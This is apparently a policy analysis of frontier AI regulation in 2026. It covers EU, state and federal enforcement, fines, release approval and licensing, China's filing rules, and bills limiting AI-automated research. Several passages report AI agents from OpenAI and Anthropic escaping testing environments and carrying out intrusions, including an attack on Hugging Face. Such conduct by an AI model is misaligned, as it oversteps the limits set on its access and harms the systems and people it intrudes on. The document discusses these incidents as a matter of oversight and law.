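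### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's first test came from the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. In October it sent both companies requests for information, seeking more detail about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December it was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open formal investigations that month or in January.

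It is uncertain whether the Act covers these events. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported that lawyers contested its reach. The Act exempts research, and both companies were running tests, but the people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the escapes could still show a failure to assess risk during internal research.

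The argument looks stronger for a model already on the market. OpenAI's test included one such model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as an unreleased one, so the company already had duties for at least one of the two. OpenAI could also object that the intrusion took place in July, when the duties were in force but the Commission could not yet impose fines. If the exemption covers the escapes anyway, the EU will be able to use its largest fines only for dangers that appear after release or that companies should have foreseen before it.

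### What a fine costs

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fines are very different in size:

| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time the company takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| New York, one repeat violation | $3 million | 0.015% | 79 minutes |
| EU | $600 million | 3% | 11 days |

A fine deters a company only if the amount, multiplied by the chance of paying it, exceeds what the company gains from the breach. Suppose the company could release a model a week earlier by skipping a promised safeguard, and the model brings in a tenth of its revenue. A week of the model's sales is worth about $38 million. Even if California were certain to impose its maximum fine for one violation, the company would gain far more than it paid. The EU's maximum fine would outweigh those sales if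 the company thought it had more than about a 6% chance of paying it.

This somewhat overstates the temptation, because sales aren't profit and a delay may only postpone them. But safeguards can cost far more than $1 million. OpenAI said its stronger security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

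The EU rule is also harder on small companies. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a laboratory with no sales could owe €15 million. The 3% limit applies only above €500 million in turnover. A California laboratory with no sales would usually face no fine under SB 53.

### Consumer-protection law

General laws against deception and unfair business practices cover more kinds of conduct than the frontier AI laws, and prosecutors have used them more readily. In California's case over the Hugging Face attack, for example, the Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a subpoena on 30 September, the day after the state served it. The state sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

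Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security, and that it accuses the company of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. The state did not need to show that the attack met SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident.

States without a frontier AI law can take the same route. Alabama issued its own subpoena to OpenAI in August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced. Florida had already sued in June, before the attack. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while the chatbot helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people towards suicide and kept children hooked. It also seeks to hold chief executive Sam Altman personally liable, whereas SB 53's fines apply only to companies.

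PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, along with damages and an order to change the company's conduct. California's SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, but the Florida case could involve many more violations. If a court counted each misled user as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $1 million with 100 users and the $600 million in the table above with 60,000. Florida still has to prove its allegations, and a court might count fewer violations.

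The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball noted reports in early October that an FTC investigation of OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. The agency then confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the CBS News report *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order that lasts for years and seek penalties if the company breaks it.

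These laws can't fully replace release rules because they work best when a company has made a false claim or somebody has been hurt. They don't require a developer to test for biological misuse before release or to tell anyone the results. Prosecutors also have fewer statements to prove false when a company says little about its safeguards, so consumer law, like SB 53, can discourage disclosure.

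### Attempts to override the states

Federal law could remove the states' power to enforce their AI rules. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, Congress rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws in July 2025, and 36 state attorneys general opposed a later attempt to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump also ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state's statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law.

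OpenAI has proposed a softer version. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's plan for "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and then override the states. OpenAI also proposes strengthening the federal centre that tests models.

One national rule would spare companies from complying with three slightly different ones, and a federal agency could draw on classified information about threats. But the duties in these laws are modest, and much of their effect depends on who can sue to enforce them. If only a federal agency could sue, an administration that disliked the rules could stop enforcing them without repealing anything. Letting state attorneys general enforce a national law too could prevent this. Bonta opposes giving Congress exclusive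 authority, citing its past deadlock over data protection and AI, Reuters reported.

### Free speech

A developer could also ask a court to strike down the duty to publish. The US First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let states require businesses to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about their services, within limits. A law that requires a business to give an opinion is much harder to defend.

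In two 2024 rulings, the federal appeals court that covers California sided with free-speech challenges to state reporting duties. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it blocked a duty to write reports on whether online services might expose children to harmful material. Those reports were for the state, not the public, so confidentiality alone does not protect a reporting duty. xAI also raised a free-speech objection in December 2025, when it sued over California's separate law on training-data documentation.

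Much of a transparency report under SB 53 looks safe from a compelled-speech challenge, because items such as the release date and supported languages are plain facts. A test result is also a fact, but a developer's conclusion that its model poses an acceptable catastrophic risk is closer to an opinion. California could answer that the law requires a company to assess its product's dangers, such as help with making a weapon, and not to take a position on lawful speech. That distinction seems sound, though a court might not apply it to every item.

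The ban on misleading statements is easier to defend because the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising. A chief executive's general remarks about the future of AI might get more protection, however. If a court struck down part of the law, the duty to report test results would probably survive more easily than a duty to explain the company's judgement of them.

### Are the penalties symbolic?

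Critics can point to the $1 million penalty limit, which a large developer earns back in under half an hour, and to ten months without public action on GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed the allegation but didn't withdraw the model or commit to a date for installing the disputed safeguards. If this is what happens when a watchdog finds a detailed discrepancy in public documents, companies have little reason to fear punishment for a breach hidden inside the company.

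The opposing view is that the fine is the least of a company's losses. An investigation takes up executives' time and can expose internal records. A finding that a company broke its own safety rules could drive away customers and give other litigants useful evidence. Companies appear to take this seriously. Anthropic has said that the FTC investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models, according to the Axios report *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

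That example supports the case for legal exposure but not for SB 53's penalties, because the FTC is using a much older power. The big investigations of 2026 also followed attacks that were already public. A break-in that makes the news can likewise damage a company's reputation, but customers can't react to a skipped test they never hear about.

The fines therefore seem nearly symbolic for the largest developers, but the duties still matter because employees and investigators can hold a company to its required framework, and false statements become riskier. Linking the maximum fine to revenue, as the EU does, would make a breach more expensive only if the state could also detect and prove it. If the $20 billion company thought it had a 1% chance of paying a $600 million fine, the expected cost would be $6 million, less than two days' sales of the model in the earlier example.

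## When governments can delay or block a release

Besides fining developers that break rules, governments can block a model's release or force its withdrawal soon afterwards. China reviews chatbots before launch. In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models, although no US law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Members of Congress and California's legislature have since proposed writing such powers into law.

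### Disclosure and permission

A developer with a duty to disclose can launch its model whatever the regulator thinks of the report, whereas a developer that needs permission has to wait for an answer. The difference matters most when no answer comes. Suppose Halden, the hypothetical company from earlier sections, plans to launch on 2 March 2027, and the regulator has its test results but hasn't responded:

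| Rule | What Halden may do on 2 March |
|---|---|
| Duty to disclose | Launch |
| Waiting period of 30 days | Launch, if it filed by 31 January |
| Approval | Keep waiting |

American merger law requires a waiting period before most large deals can close, and drug makers need approval before they can sell a new drug. The state AI laws require only disclosure. The European Commission can order a company to withdraw a model, but the company doesn't need the Commission's consent to launch it.

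### Voluntary testing and the June order

The US government began with testing agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Next Web, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were never released to the public. Developers often submit versions without the usual safeguards so that testers can check whether the models will help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. The agreements are voluntary, so the centre can warn a developer about a bad result but cannot block the release.

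Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April led the White House to consider stronger measures. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of a process that would allow models to be released only "after they've been proven safe". But the White House later postponed a signing ceremony planned for 21 May over worries about American competitiveness, and cut the proposed review from 90 days to 30, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

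President Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under its text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the process would work like this for Halden:

1. Halden can ask the government whether a model in development is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, using a classified test of cyber ability.
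2. If the model qualifies, Halden can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
3. Halden and the government together choose the partners that get early access.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public launch could be even later. The threshold depends only on cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the process.

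The order also specifies that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. An article in Just Security argues that Trump had no choice, because a permit system needs a statute and courts would quickly block one without it. Representative Don Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models as they liked (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order had laid the basis for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory.

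### Two models withdrawn and one held back

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used an export control statute to block access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 for anyone who wasn't a US citizen. Under export rules, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check users' citizenship. Customers got them back on 1 July.

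US export controls are a powerful way to delay or block a release because Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the court review that other federal agencies face. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it can't easily get a judge to review whether good evidence supported the decision.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, 12 days after the limited launch, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company to release the model broadly.

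### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works at a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article for Lawfare. He explains the reasoning more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. On his account, the government now decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. No single step created a licence, but after officials had forced one company's models off the market, the next company could hardly treat a request from the same officials as optional.

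People with different politics reached the same conclusion. One writer predicted "de facto" preapproval when Trump signed the order. The same writer declared the prediction correct in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

Conner's argument describes June and July well, but it is weaker as an account of a settled system because it relies on one order and one request within a single month, both made before the government had finished its framework. Conner also concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points to another possible motive, the administration's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of Claude, which had lasted almost a year. The article calls the outcome "the worst version" of licensing, arbitrary and applied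 only after release. Outsiders can't tell whether such an action is a security measure or a reprisal unless they know the government's criteria.

The criteria remain secret. On 3 August the White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline. It would not reveal what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with selected companies. They had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Smaller laboratories were unhappy about this, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). In October Conner still could not determine which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies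 from sharing models with foreign governments. The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because a developer could train a model on them and an attacker could learn from them. Those risks don't justify withholding the name of the official who decides, how long the review lasts or how to contest a decision.

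In September Trump and six AI companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

### China's filing system

China has had an open permission rule since August 2023, when its Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect. The rule covers services for the public in mainland China that could influence opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. A company goes through four steps:

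1. It tests its training data, its model's answers and its safeguards against a national standard, and writes a security assessment.
2. It sends the assessment and supporting documents, such as its test questions and list of blocked keywords, to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China. Officials there can question the model themselves.
3. The provincial office passes the application to the national administration for a final review.
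4. If the service passes, the administration adds it to a public list and the company can launch.

China calls this "filing", but a company that hasn't completed it can't lawfully offer the service.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When it draws 1,000 of them at random, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

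These numbers are more precise than anything in the American state laws, but they mostly measure control of content. The rules on terrorism and national security cover some severe misuse, and the 2024 version of the standard directed developers to watch for models that could help make malware or biological weapons. But it set no pass mark for that danger, so a model could pass by declining political questions while giving a skilled attacker substantial help. The measures also regulate services in China, so they don't clearly stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's weights for people elsewhere.

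The Chinese government can veto which AI products people use and what those products say. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, fears that American vetting could lead to similar control.

### The proposals in Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

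Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The original version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws alone. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have no fixed standard to cite when justifying each intervention.

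Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest on release by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people.

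| Proposal | Who decides | What they could stop | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department regulator | A dangerous model | No general need for approval before launch |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | Any release of an advanced model without approval | Approval comes before launch |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce Department regulator | A dangerous model, or progress that is too fast | Most measures would take 18 months to start |
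| Amodei's plan | US government | Risky training | A wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one |
| California's SB 27 | The legislature at first, then the state's emergency office as well | Use of a new model for AI research inside the company | From April 2027, with the length of the wait still blank |

A company that disagreed with a Commerce Department regulator could normally go to court, because general federal law lets judges review agency decisions unless Congress provides otherwise. That would be an improvement on export controls. But a lawsuit can take months, and the company may have replaced the model by then, so a short deadline for the regulator to decide would often protect the company better than an appeal.

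### Amodei's plan and SB 27

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for mandatory federal testing in June. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, Amodei expanded this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which combines risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies with limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. He rejects a general pause because it might let authoritarian states build the most powerful systems first and would postpone the benefits of AI. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios report *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

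California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December, would put a similar wait into state law. The details come from *Analyzing SB 27* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors but are frank about its faults.

The bill covers companies that have spent more than $1 billion in a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. From 1 April 2027 it would cap the share of computing power they can use for that research. It would also bar a company from using a model to automate its research until a fixed time has passed since the company last changed the model's weights.

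Suppose Halden is large enough for SB 27 to apply, the wait is 75 days, and it finishes a model on 1 May. It can sell the model that day, but its own researchers can't use it to build the next one until 15 July. If Halden fine-tunes the model on 1 June, the 75 days start again for the new version. SB 27 does almost the opposite of a release licence. It lets customers use the new model immediately, including any who want to misuse it, and restricts the developer because its main target is AI that speeds up AI research.

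From July 2027 the Office of Emergency Services could set further limits, but it would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The attorney general could seek a court order and a fine for each day of a violation, up to $1 million or a percentage of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. SB 53 leaves open how to count violations, while this bill counts them by the day. The bill leaves the percentage, the cap and the wait blank.

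Lifland and colleagues' main worry is the exemption for models below 10^25 operations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model just under the threshold might do research better than an older, larger one whose wait has ended. Developers could also choose how to measure their computing power, and independent checks of their reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. The group estimates, "quite optimistically", that the bill could provide about a year of extra time.

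Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, but writes that he would not have endorsed it a year earlier because of the risk that limits would be badly run or excessive. Some OpenAI employees back the bill, but another employee had mixed feelings about it because of the cap on a share of computing power.

### The case for approval before release

A fine after release can't undo permanent harm, such as deaths in an epidemic that a model helped someone start, and the developer may not have enough money to compensate the survivors. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is tiny compared with the harm from an epidemic. An approval rule also binds a company's domestic rivals, which partly addresses the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause.

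The case for requiring approval is strongest for open weights, because the government can't take them back after launch the way it took back Anthropic's hosted models in June. But American law may also make approval hardest for open weights. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, argues that a series of rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate them. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech, but would build free-speech protections into any licence for them. Fast court review and a narrow definition of the danger would be sensible protections even if judges decided that weights are not speech.

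### The case against it, and some replies

A 30-day delay would hold up about $164 million in sales for the company in the last section, which has $20 billion in revenue and gets a tenth of it from its new model. One estimate puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models, and the delay would use up about a third of that lead. RANE warns that federal limits could hand Chinese rivals a victory. Officials can avoid some of the delay by testing a model while its developer is still testing it. A delay would be hardest to justify for a model that adds little to what people can already download.

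A licensing requirement can also protect established companies from competition, because they have the lawyers and contacts to get a licence. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* warns that it would become a "competitive moat". A high threshold addresses much of this concern, since a start-up that builds on someone else's model wouldn't need a licence, but a newcomer that trains its own frontier model still would. The secret federal framework may be worse for such a newcomer than a public licence, because a company can't prepare for criteria it hasn't seen.

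**Political abuse.** A government that can hold up a company's revenue by blocking a release can ask the company for favours. The James Madison Institute expects governments to set reasonable conditions at first and make demands about speech later. Conner imagines an administration that gives one political party early access to a new model before an election and withholds it from the other. A statute could reduce the danger by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a deadline after which the company can launch, but an official can always find a technical reason to refuse. The administration already had this kind of leverage in June without any of those protections, so refusing to pass a licensing law doesn't keep politics out of releases.

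The hardest objection to answer is that the tests are weak. Suppose 50 models a year need approval and two of them are too dangerous to release. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones would on average stop 1.6 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones, and let 0.4 dangerous ones through. Three-quarters of the models it stopped would be safe. The test could still be worth using if safe models were delayed by only a few weeks and releasing a dangerous one would kill thousands of people. It would do more harm than good if officials held safe models back for a year, or if companies treated approval as proof of safety and cut their own testing.

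The error rates depend on the people who run the tests. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a requirement for federal testing would be only as strong as the testing centre's staff and tools. It adds that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, government testers might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. But the White House pushed out one of the centre's directors, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, and by November the centre had no permanent leader.

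Approval before release also does not address harm during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face. To address that harm, a government needs authority over what happens inside the company before a model is ready for approval. AB 1 would be a step toward that authority.
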